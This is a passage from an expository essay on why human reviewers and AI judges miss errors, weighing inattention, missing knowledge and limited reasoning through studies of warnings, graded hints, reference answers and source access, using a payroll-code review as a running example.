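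Mamede and colleagues presented the tasks as unrelated studies and revealed the correct diagnoses only after the knowledge test, so feedback could not inflate the scores. Random assignment determined which four of the eight cases were misleading for each resident. The researchers used the time spent on each case as a sign of how thoroughly a resident had reasoned, and residents spent about four seconds longer on misleading cases than on the others. The less knowledgeable and more knowledgeable halves of the residents had similar years of practice and rated their experience with the diseases almost identically, at 2.41 and 2.43 out of 5, so a study that used experience as a substitute for knowledge would have missed the difference in knowledge between them.

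Residents took the test after making their diagnoses, so those who thought of the right disease might have scored better because they had just rehearsed its findings. But this should also have produced a difference in errors between the two halves on the other four cases, where they made similar numbers of these errors. A more serious limitation is that each resident received one knowledge score averaged over all the diseases. The score can predict who is prone to this bias, but it can't show whether a resident who misdiagnosed a particular patient didn't know the finding that would have corrected her. Time is also a crude measure of reasoning, since two people can reason very differently in the same number of seconds.

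### Estimating knowledge from the misses

Sometimes nobody has tested the reviewers, and the company has only their verdicts. Designers of tutoring software face the same problem when a student gives a wrong answer, and their usual model treats it as either ignorance or a slip, meaning an error made despite knowing the skill. Applied to checking, the model uses three quantities:

k = the chance that the reviewer knows the fact

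s = the chance that she misses the error despite knowing it

g = the chance that she catches it without knowing the fact

Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a reviewer who missed the error knew the fact:

P(knew | missed) = ks / (ks + (1 − k)(1 − g))

Suppose 70 of 100 reviewers know the rule (k = 0.7), and 14 of those 70 miss the error anyway (s = 0.2). Of the 30 who don't know the rule, 3 still catch the error (g = 0.1) and 27 miss it. The chance that a reviewer who missed the error knew the rule is then 14/41, or about 0.34, which seems to favour training. If s is 0.4 instead, and k and g stay the same, 28 of the reviewers who know the rule miss the error, and the chance rises to 28/55, or about 0.51.

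In tutoring research, proposed ceilings for s range from 0.1 to 0.5, according to the course page *KT Learning Lab 1*. With the same k and g, those ceilings give chances of 0.21 and 0.56 that a miss came from someone who knew the fact. Even a ceiling of 0.5 may be too low for error detection. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiment, people fell for 52% of the distorted questions whose facts they could supply. If k is 73.2% and the total miss rate is 54%, as in that experiment, about 70% of the misses came from people who knew the fact. This figure is rough because k also covers the sound questions, which had contained the correct name.

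The miss rate alone does not show how many of the reviewers who missed the error knew the rule. The original values of k = 0.7, s = 0.2 and g = 0.1 produce 41 misses in 100. So do k = 0.9, s = 0.4 and g = 0.5, but then 36 of the 41 reviewers who missed the error knew the rule. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, raised this problem for tutoring systems, where infinitely many sets of values predict the same student performance but imply different things about what students know. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, dispute that this is a true identifiability problem. A student's full sequence of right and wrong answers contains more information than an average error rate, and under mild conditions it can determine the values, but there is no such sequence when each reviewer gives a single verdict.

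Baker, Corbett and Aleven (2008), in *More Accurate Student Modeling through Contextual Estimation of Slip and Guess Probabilities*, introduced a way to estimate, for each wrong answer, the chance that it was a slip, meaning an error by a student who knew the skill. The estimate uses the student's estimated knowledge and her next two answers on the same skill. If she probably knew the skill already and gets both right, the error was probably a slip. An experimenter could copy this by planting two further errors that depend on the daily overtime rule. A reviewer who misses the weekly sum but catches both later errors probably knew the rule, unless she learned it from the file in between. Finding the first may also make her more alert to the second.

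Judging carelessness from behaviour, for instance by treating a very fast approval as careless, can give different results from the slip method. Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Carelessness Detection using Performance Factor Analysis*, compared the two methods on 4,880 wrong answers by middle-school students playing a game about decimals. Their new behavioural method used 17 features, such as the time a student took, to predict errors that the student's estimated knowledge did not explain. Both methods put the average chance of carelessness at about 47%, but their estimates were negatively correlated (−0.21). Students whom the slip method rated as more careless did better on a later test, after allowing for their estimated knowledge, while those whom the behavioural method rated as more careless did worse.

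Zhang and colleagues had no independent record of which errors were careless, so they could not tell which method was right. They suspect the methods measure different things. The slip method can find carelessness only in students who have the skill, while the behavioural method also counts students who rush through problems they couldn't have solved. A reviewer who skims the overtime function without knowing the contract is careless in the behavioural sense, but she would have missed the error even if she had read it slowly.

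## Warning the evaluator that an error is there

Experimenters can test more directly whether a reviewer who skimmed the overtime function would have caught the error if she had read the function properly. They tell her that the file contains an error, without saying what or where it is, and let her check it again. The warning gives her a reason to look but no information about the contract. If she now finds the weekly sum, she presumably knew enough to find it before, and her miss looks like inattention.

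This inference rests on four assumptions: the warning did not give her knowledge she needed and lacked, she would not have found the error by rereading the file without the warning, she found it rather than guessed it, and she had not noticed it earlier and kept quiet. If any of these is false, the experimenter will tend to blame inattention too often.

The result is harder to interpret if the reviewer still misses the error after the warning. She may not know the relevant fact, but she may also have been unable to complete the reasoning or have searched the wrong part of a long file.

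### Hints of increasing strength

Experimenters can learn more about the misses that a warning does not recover by giving further hints, each of which reveals a little more.

| Hint | In the payroll review | What recovery suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Look again | "Please check the file once more." | A lapse on the first reading, or too little time |
| An error exists | "This file contains an error." | Inattention, or a doubt she had not reported |
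| It is here | "The error is in the overtime function." | She had not examined that part closely |
| This is the fact | "The contract counts overtime beyond 8 hours a day." | Missing knowledge or unused knowledge |
| This is why it is wrong | "The code pays no overtime for a week of 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5 hours." | Limited reasoning |

At the last step, the reviewer only has to follow the explanation and agree. If she still objects, the experimenter should listen, because she may know a reason why the planted change is not an error.

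A reviewer who gets the hints one at a time has already read the function several times when she learns about the contract, and she might have caught the error on the next reading even without that hint. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning each reviewer to a step, giving her all the hints up to that step at once, and letting her look at the function once more. This takes many more reviewers, but the difference in recovery between neighbouring groups then comes from the added hint.

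Telling a reviewer where the error is can also help her infer what it is. If she has never seen the contract but is told that the overtime function is wrong, and she can see that its arithmetic is right, she may conclude that the 40-hour limit is the problem. Asking her to correct the code shows whether she knows what the limit should be.

*It's the Psychology Stupid* (Oliveira, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2014) reports a short version of such a series with 47 participants, mostly professional developers. Each participant worked through six short programs, all with different security flaws. The questions on the first two programs did not mention security. For the next two, the researchers asked whether the code could produce unexpected results, and for the last two they said that it had a security flaw and asked what it was. Average scores for identifying the flaw were 0.31, 0.90 and 1.10 out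 of 2. Most of the gain came with the vague question about unexpected results, which suggests that many participants knew enough to see a problem once they looked for one. The researchers counted 25 participants who knew about a vulnerability but did not connect it with the code in front of them.

However, everyone got the hints in the same order, so by the last programs participants had more practice and more reason to suspect a security study. The low score at the start is also hard to interpret. The researchers had asked participants to modify the first two programs and consider improvements, so some may have seen a flaw but thought it was outside the task.

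### A warning after a code review

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation* (2021), tested a warning on 146 people, more than half of them working software developers. Each participant reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays, containing one of two vulnerabilities chosen at random. One was SQL injection, in which the code pasted an employee number from the user straight into a database command, so an attacker could type in part of a command instead. In the other, the code calculated the price of extra holiday without checking that the number of days was positive, so an employee who entered minus five days would receive money.

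Both flaws come from failing to check what a user enters, and reviewers could find either from the code they were shown. But SQL injection is a textbook attack, while a reviewer has to think of trying a negative quantity herself. The code also contained an ordinary bug as a check on effort. In the first review, 39 of the 80 people whose code had the SQL injection found this bug, as did 37 of the 66 whose code had the unchecked quantity, so the two groups seem to have tried about equally hard.

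The researchers did not mention security until after the first review. They then told participants that the study was about security, defined a software vulnerability, and asked about their security knowledge and habits. Next, they warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. Participants could review the code again unless they thought they had already found the vulnerability. Finally, the researchers showed them the vulnerability and asked those who had missed it why.

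| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found after the warning | 13 of 28 (46%) | 7 of 52 (13%) |
| Never found | 15 | 45 |

The article's text gives 18% for the unchecked quantity in the first review, but 14 of 66 is 21%.

The 28 people who missed the SQL injection were probably weaker reviewers on average than the 52 who missed the unchecked quantity, because the SQL injection was easier to find. Even so, they were far more likely to find the flaw they had missed once they were warned. Many of them evidently knew about SQL injection but had not been looking for it. For the unchecked quantity, knowing that there was a vulnerability was rarely enough. Everyone knows that numbers can be negative, but most reviewers may not have thought to try one, much as the payroll reviewer has to think of an uneven week. That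 failure would be limited reasoning. Others may never have learned that attackers exploit unchecked quantities, which would be missing knowledge. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

The people who never found the unchecked quantity mentioned lack of attention 10 times and a focus on other aspects of the code 9 times, but lack of knowledge or experience only 6 times. Yet the researchers had told them about the vulnerability and invited them to look again, which should have helped if inattention was the main problem. They gave their reasons after seeing the flaw, when it may have looked so obvious that carelessness seemed the only explanation. The warning may also have been too vague to lead them to the right line. Most of the researchers' measures of security knowledge and practice were related to missing this flaw, which is some evidence that knowledge mattered more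 than the stated reasons suggest.

Another 8 mentions came from people who had mistaken the control bug for the vulnerability. The second review was optional for anyone who thought they had found the vulnerability, so some of these people may never have looked again. Their failure to find it is therefore weak evidence about what they knew. An experimenter can prevent this problem by telling such reviewers that the vulnerability is something else, or by leaving out other errors that fit the warning.

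It is also unclear how much of the recovery came from the warning. The definition and the questionnaire could have reminded people of SQL injection before they read the warning. The study also had no second-look control, a group that checks the work again with no new help. Braz and colleagues report a highly significant effect of warning people, but their test compares the 20 who improved with the number who got worse. Nobody could get worse, because the second count included only people who had missed the flaw. The test therefore shows only that some people find a vulnerability on a second review, whatever the reason.

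Nobody newly reported the control bug in the second review, but this doesn't supply the missing comparison. Participants were by then looking for a security flaw, so they had little reason to search for an ordinary bug or report one.

### What a second look recovers by itself

Suppose 200 reviewers have missed the error in the payroll code. The experimenter warns 100 of them, chosen at random, that the file contains an error. She asks the other 100, the second-look control, only to check the file again. Of the warned reviewers, 25 now find the error, compared with 10 in the control group. Without the control, she would have credited the warning with all 25 recoveries. About 10 would probably have happened anyway, so the warning accounts for an estimated 15 percentage points at most. Even with 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 5 to 25 points.

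Some of the 10 recoveries in the control group may have come from reviewers who skipped the overtime function the first time, and others from reviewers who needed a few more minutes to think of an uneven week. The 15 points are therefore an estimate of what the warning adds, and inattention could account for more of the misses than that.

The request to look again must not itself suggest that something is wrong. If the experimenter returns only the files in which reviewers missed an error, the reviewers will soon treat the request as a warning. She also has to return files with no errors and files in which they caught the error.

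In *Think Twice* (2020), Mamede, Hautz and colleagues ran a second-look control of this kind with 167 physicians who had just sat the Swiss board exam in internal medicine. The physicians diagnosed eight difficult written cases as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. They saw each case again immediately after their first diagnosis, whether or not it was right. One group then gave a final diagnosis. The other groups first wrote down findings that supported their initial diagnosis, findings that contradicted it, or both.

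In the group without instructions, the average score rose from 0.21 to 0.23 out of 1. The other groups gained 0.07, 0.04 and 0.06. Mamede, Hautz and colleagues conclude that returning to the case was enough to improve accuracy, but the significant improvement they report is for all four groups together, and the group without instructions gained least. The groups' gains did not differ significantly (p = 0.15), so with about 40 physicians in each group, it remains uncertain whether the instructions helped. The groups with instructions also spent longer on the second look, at 108 to 129 seconds per case compared with 79.

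The physicians without instructions had missed 0.79 of the available score and recovered 0.02 on a second look, about one fortieth of what they had missed. At that rate, a second look alone would have recovered about one of the 28 missed SQL injections. But finding a flaw in code differs from making a hard diagnosis, and the questionnaire about security gave the code reviewers more reason to change their minds. Measuring how much repetition contributes would require a control group doing the same task.

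### Guesses and lowered thresholds

If reviewers only have to accept or reject a file, a warning will appear to recover every miss, because anyone who believes it will reject the file. The experimenter therefore has to ask where the error is, and even then some reviewers will be right by luck. Suppose the payroll file has ten functions and she counts a recovery whenever a reviewer names the right one. Let r be the share of warned reviewers who really find the error, and suppose the rest each pick a function at random. With 25 apparent recoveries in 100,

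0.25 = r + (1 − r) × 0.1

r = (0.25 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.17

About 17 reviewers found the error and 8 guessed. If the 10 in the second-look control had no reason to guess, the warning accounts for only about 7 points (17 − 10) rather than 15 (25 − 10).

Asking reviewers to explain or correct the error removes most of this problem, since few people would guess daily overtime. An explanation or correction is more important when hints are stronger, because there are fewer places to guess. A reviewer who knows that the error is in one of three lines and picks one at random will be right a third of the time.

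A warning can also lower the reporting threshold. Ana, the reviewer who reports only what she is nearly certain of, would recover 23 of her 40 misses if a warning moved her threshold to the neutral point. She would do so without knowing more or reading more closely, but she would also raise more false alarms. If she is certain that a file is faulty, she has even less reason to hold back and may report whatever looks most suspicious. Some participants in the experiment by Braz and colleagues described something similar. In explaining why they found the SQL injection only in the second review, participants mentioned three times that they had seen it in the first but weren't confident it was a problem.

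A warning may simply make reviewers readier to complain. The experimenter can measure this effect by giving the same warning to reviewers of a sound version of the file. If they object to the overtime function nearly as often as reviewers of the faulty version, the warning has mainly made people readier to complain. But the warning is false for the sound version, so the experimenter has to explain the deception afterwards, and those reviewers may distrust her next warning. Telling everyone that some of the files contain an error avoids the deception, but it is a weaker warning.

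### Instructions before the review

Experimenters can also avoid the second-look problem by having each person review the code once, with or without a prompt. Braz and Aeberhard did this in their experiment on security instructions, randomly assigning participants to four groups. The code registered users for a website and contained two vulnerabilities. One was an error message that could write personal data to a log file, and the other was the use of MD5, an outdated algorithm, to protect passwords. Three groups read a definition of a vulnerability and learned that the researchers were interested in security. One of these groups also received a general checklist with 22 items, and another received a checklist with 7 items tailored to the code. Both checklists covered the two flaws.

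| Group | Found the data leak | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Security instructions | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Instructions and general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Instructions and tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The eightfold increase that Braz and Aeberhard report is in the odds of finding at least one flaw. The share of people who found one tripled, from 24% (8 of 33) without instructions to 72% (84 of 117) with them.

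Because reviewers were assigned to groups at random, the counts can also be used to estimate how many misses the instructions would have prevented. MD5 was missed by 79% of reviewers without the instructions and 39% of those with only the instructions. If the instructions never caused anyone to miss the flaw, they would have prevented about half of the misses in the group without them. The same calculation gives 45% for the data leak. This is stronger evidence for inattention than the 2021 result, because both groups saw the code only once.

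Even so, some of those reviewers may have lacked a fact. Participants worked online and could search the web, and one person with a checklist looked up how strong MD5 was. The instructions contained no facts about the algorithm, but a reviewer who read them and then looked it up would still have learned something new. Three reviewers without instructions said that finding the MD5 flaw was not their responsibility, so a clearer description of the task might have been enough for them.

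The checklists were stronger hints than the instructions, because they named kinds of fault to look for, but they brought no significant further improvement. People who missed MD5 despite having a checklist mostly cited lack of knowledge, and one had thought the algorithm was a good choice. A checklist item about choosing a secure algorithm does not help someone who believes MD5 is secure. People with checklists who missed the data leak instead cited lack of attention or a focus on something else, and a few participants had ignored the checklist or read it only after reviewing the code. The misses that remained after the instructions therefore had mixed causes. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could also have failed to detect a modest benefit from the checklists.

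### Knowing how to correct an error

Research on editing also suggests that people miss many errors they know how to correct. In *Error-Correction in Text*, Plumb and colleagues (1994) had high school and college students correct planted errors in two texts under three conditions. They wanted to know whether people leave errors uncorrected because they lack the necessary knowledge (a "knowledge deficit") or because they have it but don't use it (a "processing deficit"). In both age groups, failing to detect the errors was a bigger obstacle than not knowing how to correct them.

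In *Text Revision*, Hacker and colleagues (1994) measured error detection and correction separately. Participants first looked for spelling, grammar and meaning errors in a text, and in a later session they tried to correct the same errors in workbook-style exercises. People needed to know how to correct a grammar or meaning error in order to detect it, but that knowledge was not enough. For spelling errors, knowing the correct form may have been sufficient.

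Being told to look for errors was not enough either. In a second experiment, Hacker and colleagues had some participants answer questions about either the text's meaning or its surface features. Both groups detected nearly twice as many meaning errors as participants who answered no questions, but no more spelling or grammar errors. All the participants were already searching for errors, so the questions probably changed how they read. Plumb and colleagues suggest that readers may lack strategies for finding errors, lack motivation, or misunderstand the task. A warning could motivate a reader or clarify the task, but it would not give her a strategy, so she could still miss an error that she has the knowledge to detect.

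### Careless and hopeless reasoners

The bat-and-ball problem shows that a warning can help very little even when nearly everyone has the knowledge to find the error. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1, which is only 90 cents more, and almost anyone can do that subtraction.

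In *The formation and revision of intuitions* (2023), Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick tested increasingly strong hints on the bat-and-ball problem. Sex, Drugs and Economics' blog post *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) reports their results and quotes the paper at length. In five studies with 3,219 participants, they compared people who received a warning with people who did not. The warning "Be careful! Many people miss this problem" raised the share of correct answers from 13% to 23%. In the other comparisons, the effect of a warning ranged from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 17.

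In eight experiments with 7,766 participants, Meyer and Frederick told people that 10 cents was not the answer to the bat-and-ball problem. This raised the share of correct answers by 16 to 23 points, but many people still failed. The researchers call people "careless" if they answer 10 cents and change to 5 when told that 10 is wrong, and "hopeless" if they are still unable or unwilling to work out the answer. Carelessness in this sense is close to inattention, although ruling out 10 cents also makes a correct guess more likely.

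People can be "hopeless" for reasons other than limited reasoning. Meyer and Frederick gave their strongest hints with a version of the problem in which the bat and ball cost $110, which Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) reproduces. When they asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5, the share of correct answers more than doubled, but only to 31%. When they told people that the answer was $5 and asked them to enter it, 77% did so. The other 23% cannot all have been unable to copy a number. Some probably did not read the hint or did not believe it. An experimenter who warns reviewers should therefore check that they have read and understood the warning before drawing conclusions from those who still miss the error.

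Meyer and Frederick suggest that people do check their intuitive answer but accept it if it is roughly right, much as people accept Moses in place of Noah. When they reduced the price difference between the bat and the ball, the intuitive answer fitted the problem less well, and correct answers rose from 14% to 57%. If this explanation is right, a warning may lead someone to repeat the same loose check. A payroll reviewer might confirm again that five 8-hour days make 40 hours and be satisfied.

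People may also defend an answer because they produced it. CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, an article about the same research, describes an experiment in which one group was told that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10. Another group worked out the prices from the bat-and-ball problem, and most gave those same wrong figures. Meyer and Frederick then asked everyone whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone who had been told the prices said they did, but three quarters of those who had produced the figures themselves tried to justify a $100 difference. A reviewer who has approved the payroll code may likewise defend her verdict after a warning, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that she lacks the knowledge or reasoning to find the error.

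Comparing reviewers who are warned after approving the code with reviewers who are warned before seeing it can reveal whether approving it makes the error harder to find. Suppose 20 of 100 reviewers find the error in an ordinary review, and 20 of the remaining 80 find it after a warning, for a total of 40. If 55 of another 100 reviewers find it when warned before their only review, at least some people in the first group missed it because their warning came later. Having already approved the code is a likely reason, since the first group found the error less often despite being able to look twice.

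## Supplying the relevant facts

The experimenter can give some reviewers the relevant fact without telling them that the code contains an error. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 reviewers without the employment contract missed the weekly overtime sum, compared with 40 of another 100 who had it. Because the experimenter randomly chose who got the contract, they conclude that not having the fact caused the extra misses.

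That conclusion is sound only if the contract gave reviewers the overtime rule and no other help. If it also drew their attention to the overtime function or made the inference for them, the experimenter will blame missing knowledge for misses that inattention or limited reasoning caused. If reviewers misread the contract or think it is out of date, they will still lack the rule in practice, and she may wrongly conclude that missing knowledge did not cause their misses.

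Giving reviewers the contract also reminds those who already knew the rule. A knowledge test some weeks earlier can show how large this effect is. If the contract reduces misses as much among reviewers who passed the test as among those who failed it, it is working largely as a reminder.

When the evaluator is an AI model, the experimenter can test a single miss, because the model can check the same work again with no memory of the first check. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe a case in which a user asked an AI assistant how much it would cost to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A model judging this reply without the passages found no error in three separate runs, but it caught the error when it was given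 the passages.

Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger dataset with three judge models. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 50%. The highest score without the source material was 58.7%, and the lowest with it was 77.5%.

### Hints hidden in the fact

A reviewer who receives a single sentence about daily overtime will probably guess that the overtime function matters. The experimenter can find out how much this hint contributes by varying what she supplies. These are invented results for four groups of 100 reviewers:

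| What reviewers received | Missed the error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 |
| A staff handbook as long as the contract, with nothing about overtime | 76 |
| The whole contract | 40 |
| The overtime clause alone | 25 |

The handbook controls for the effects of having any document, such as a feeling that the task must be serious. Its group missed 36 more errors than the contract group, probably because of the contract's contents. The group given only the clause missed 15 fewer than the contract group, perhaps because the clause directed them to the overtime function, or because some reviewers with the whole contract never found the clause. A fifth group could receive a different overtime clause, such as one setting pay at one and a half times the normal rate, which would direct reviewers to the same function without revealing the daily limit. If this group also caught the error more often than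 the handbook group, some of the original clause's benefit would be due to drawing attention to the function.

The experimenter still needs a group that receives no material, because irrelevant material can lower scores. Kumar and colleagues had two AI models answer factual questions. The models scored 31.6% and 44.6% with no material, 20.0% and 20.4% with irrelevant material, and 92.6% and 94.8% with all the relevant material. An experimenter who compared only the relevant and irrelevant conditions would overstate the benefit of the facts by about 12 and 24 percentage points.

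Putting the needed fact among many others makes it less of a hint, but the evaluator then has to find it. Mixing the true source with ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors the AI judges found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The drop would probably be larger for people, if only because reading eleven documents would leave them less time for the code. Separating the effect of this lost time from the benefit of the fact requires varying the time allowed as well.

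Another way to weaken the hint is to supply the facts before reviewers see the work. They could attend a session on the contract the day before, take a short quiz on thirty of its rules, and then review the code without the contract. But a reviewer can learn a rule and still not use it, as in the experiments on the Moses illusion. If reviewers who passed the quiz still miss the overtime error more often than those with the contract on their desks, the difference reflects unused knowledge, overnight forgetting, and any hint the document itself gave.

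### Facts that contain the answer

A reviewer given the contract must still think of a week with both long and short days. A note saying that someone who works 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5 hours is owed 6 hours of overtime gives her such an example, as the last of the graded hints does. If the note leads her to catch the error, she may have lacked the rule, or she may have known it but been unable to see how the code broke it.

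Experiments on AI judges often have this problem because they supply a reference answer, a correct answer to compare with the one under review. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 answers from six AI models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Human graders marked each answer right or wrong. Models then judged the answers with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with one written by a person. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders, where 1 is perfect.

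| | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The judge's own reference roughly controls for the effect of extra text, since it adds nothing the judge could not have produced. On the questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, this reference made almost no difference, while the human reference tripled GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders. Some of that increase may be artificial, because the graders saw the same human reference. Even so, the model evidently needed information it could not generate.

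The human references included the full working as well as the result. In one question, a company leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The judge needs the accounting rule, which spreads the total rent of $21,000 evenly over the lease. It also has to calculate that nine months' rent is $7,875, so the company must record $4,875 on top of the $3,000 it has paid. Giving some judges only the rule, and others the worked answer, would show how often the rule was enough.

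*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a judge without a reference answer must in effect solve the question again. If so, a reference answer removes most of the need for reasoning as well as the need for knowledge. The same is probably true for people. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two raters assessed AI answers to legal questions with access to the official answers and the relevant legal documents. They agreed closely (kappa 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the paper says the task did not require specialised legal expertise. But the raters could mostly compare the AI answers with the official ones, so their agreement does not show that they could have judged the answers from the documents alone.

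A reference answer can also make judging worse when a task has many acceptable answers. Kumar and colleagues had AI judges check news summaries against the original articles. Seeing the article raised the judges' precision, the share of their complaints that pointed to a real error, but adding a correct reference summary undid 82% of that gain. The judges may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. A payroll reviewer given a correct version of the code might do the same.

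### Whether the evaluator believes the fact

An evaluator who has always worked with a 40-hour weekly limit may assume that a contract with a daily limit is a draft, or that it covers other employees. She will then still miss the error after being given the contract, even though she misses it because she doesn't know the company's rule.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether AI judges accept a reference that conflicts with what they know. They replaced correct reference answers with false ones and asked thirteen models to grade other answers strictly against the supplied reference. On science questions with a randomly chosen false reference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-4o often rejected answers that matched the reference exactly. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. When the replacement agreed with what a judge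 already believed, accuracy hardly changed, so the judges could follow the instructions and the conflict caused the failures.

Evaluators are sometimes right to distrust a supplied fact. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent. An evaluator who relied on those would have marked good answers as faulty, so the experimenter has to verify the facts she supplies. After the review, she can also ask reviewers how the contract defines overtime and whether they think it applies to the employees in the file. If a reviewer answers both questions correctly but still missed the error, limited reasoning or inattention becomes a more likely explanation.

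### Access to sources

Outside an experiment, nobody knows in advance which fact an evaluator will need, so organisations give her a document store or a web browser. She then has to realise that she needs to look something up, find it and judge whether the source is reliable. A reviewer who could have opened the contract at any time may miss the overtime error because she saw no reason to doubt a 40-hour week. Her failure does not rule out that being shown the rule would have helped her.

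GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, gave an early measure of how little web access can help. The questions were designed to be hard to answer by searching. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that highly skilled non-experts got 34% right, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. Experts in the relevant fields got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that they later identified as flawed.

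Each question had four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. If people who couldn't work out an answer guessed at random, the non-experts found about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%:

(0.34 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.12

(0.65 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.53

Access to published facts clearly did not replace expertise on these questions. But the result doesn't show whether the experts knew facts that are hard to find, knew which facts mattered, or reasoned better from them. Giving non-experts the facts that an expert used, without the solution, would help separate these explanations. The participants were also answering questions rather than checking someone else's answers, and the questions were designed to resist searching. A reviewer can look up a contract's overtime rule far more easily than the answer to such a question.

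GPQA is now mainly of historical interest as a test of AI. When it appeared, GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond set, GPQA's 198 hardest questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the scores no longer distinguish between them. The best models now correctly answer nearly all of the questions that most non-experts got wrong even with web access, and those non-experts would have difficulty finding the few remaining errors by searching.

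Recchia and colleagues studied evaluators in that position in *Confirmation bias*. In the first of their two experiments, 192 people each chose between two possible answers to four questions, which covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. They could question an AI model, GPT-3.5, but could not search the web. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers, because the researchers had chosen the questions so that it was right on three out of four. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions where the model was wrong.

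In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's long answers to 48 questions from similar fields and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. The AI was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. They scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without the list. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

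Participants who earned an extra $15 for almost every correct answer also grew more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. The odds participants gave to the correct answer roughly doubled on average, but this doesn't establish that research helped. The AI was right three times in four, so a person who simply grew more confident in everything it said would show an increase too. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have trusted the AI's conclusion more whenever they found support for any of its claims. A payroll reviewer could make the same mistake by confirming that the tax rates in the code are correct and then trusting the overtime function.

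Everyone in the second experiment could search the web, so the experiment does not show how much web access itself contributed. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment. This group was small and not randomly assigned, but the two scores suggest that much of the needed information was available online and that other participants failed to find it or interpret it correctly.

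Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people consulting an AI model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The reanalysis suggests that people may have answered the questions they already knew and otherwise accepted the model's answers. They could then outperform the model without being able to tell when it was wrong. The message counts are only indirect evidence, since harder questions could also lead to longer conversations. But if this explanation is right, people's advantage over the model should shrink as models become able to answer the questions their evaluators already can. Testing each participant's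 knowledge beforehand would show how much of their success came from what they already knew.

AI reviewers with access to sources can fail for similar reasons. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, gave three AI coding tools the full contents of software projects and had them review changes to the files that instruct coding agents. The tools raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that human reviewers raised. Yang and colleagues argue that missing context cannot explain this, because the tools had the whole project. But a tool with the whole project may not consult the relevant part, and about a third of one tool's reviews were brief dismissals. Many of the human concerns also depended on what the maintainers wanted, which the project files may not have recorded.

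Sometimes the sources supplied cannot contain the relevant fact. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), AI judges checked answers about research on perovskite solar cells. Many of the answers concerned statistics across many papers. Eight retrieved passages could not provide a median for the whole literature, so they did not make up for the lack of an answer key.

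### When the documentation gives the rule away

A comparison between evaluators who are given a fact and evaluators who aren't also fails if the second group has the fact anyway. This happened in one of Zietsman's (2026) small experiments on AI code review. The experiment used five short functions, each with a planted bug that broke an industry convention, such as the way bond markets estimate an interest rate between two known ones. The AI model Claude was supposed to review the code without being told the conventions, but the docstrings, the descriptions at the top of each function, stated them. Claude could therefore find the bugs by comparing each description with the code below it.

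Zietsman replaced the docstrings with neutral ones and ran the reviews again, five times for each function. Claude caught three of the bugs every time and one bug four times, but it never caught the interest-rate bug. In all five reviews of the interest-rate function, it raised a different concern and declared the code correct. The neutral versions still contained clues. For instance, the fixed number 365 in an insurance calculation looks suspicious even to a programmer who knows nothing about insurance.

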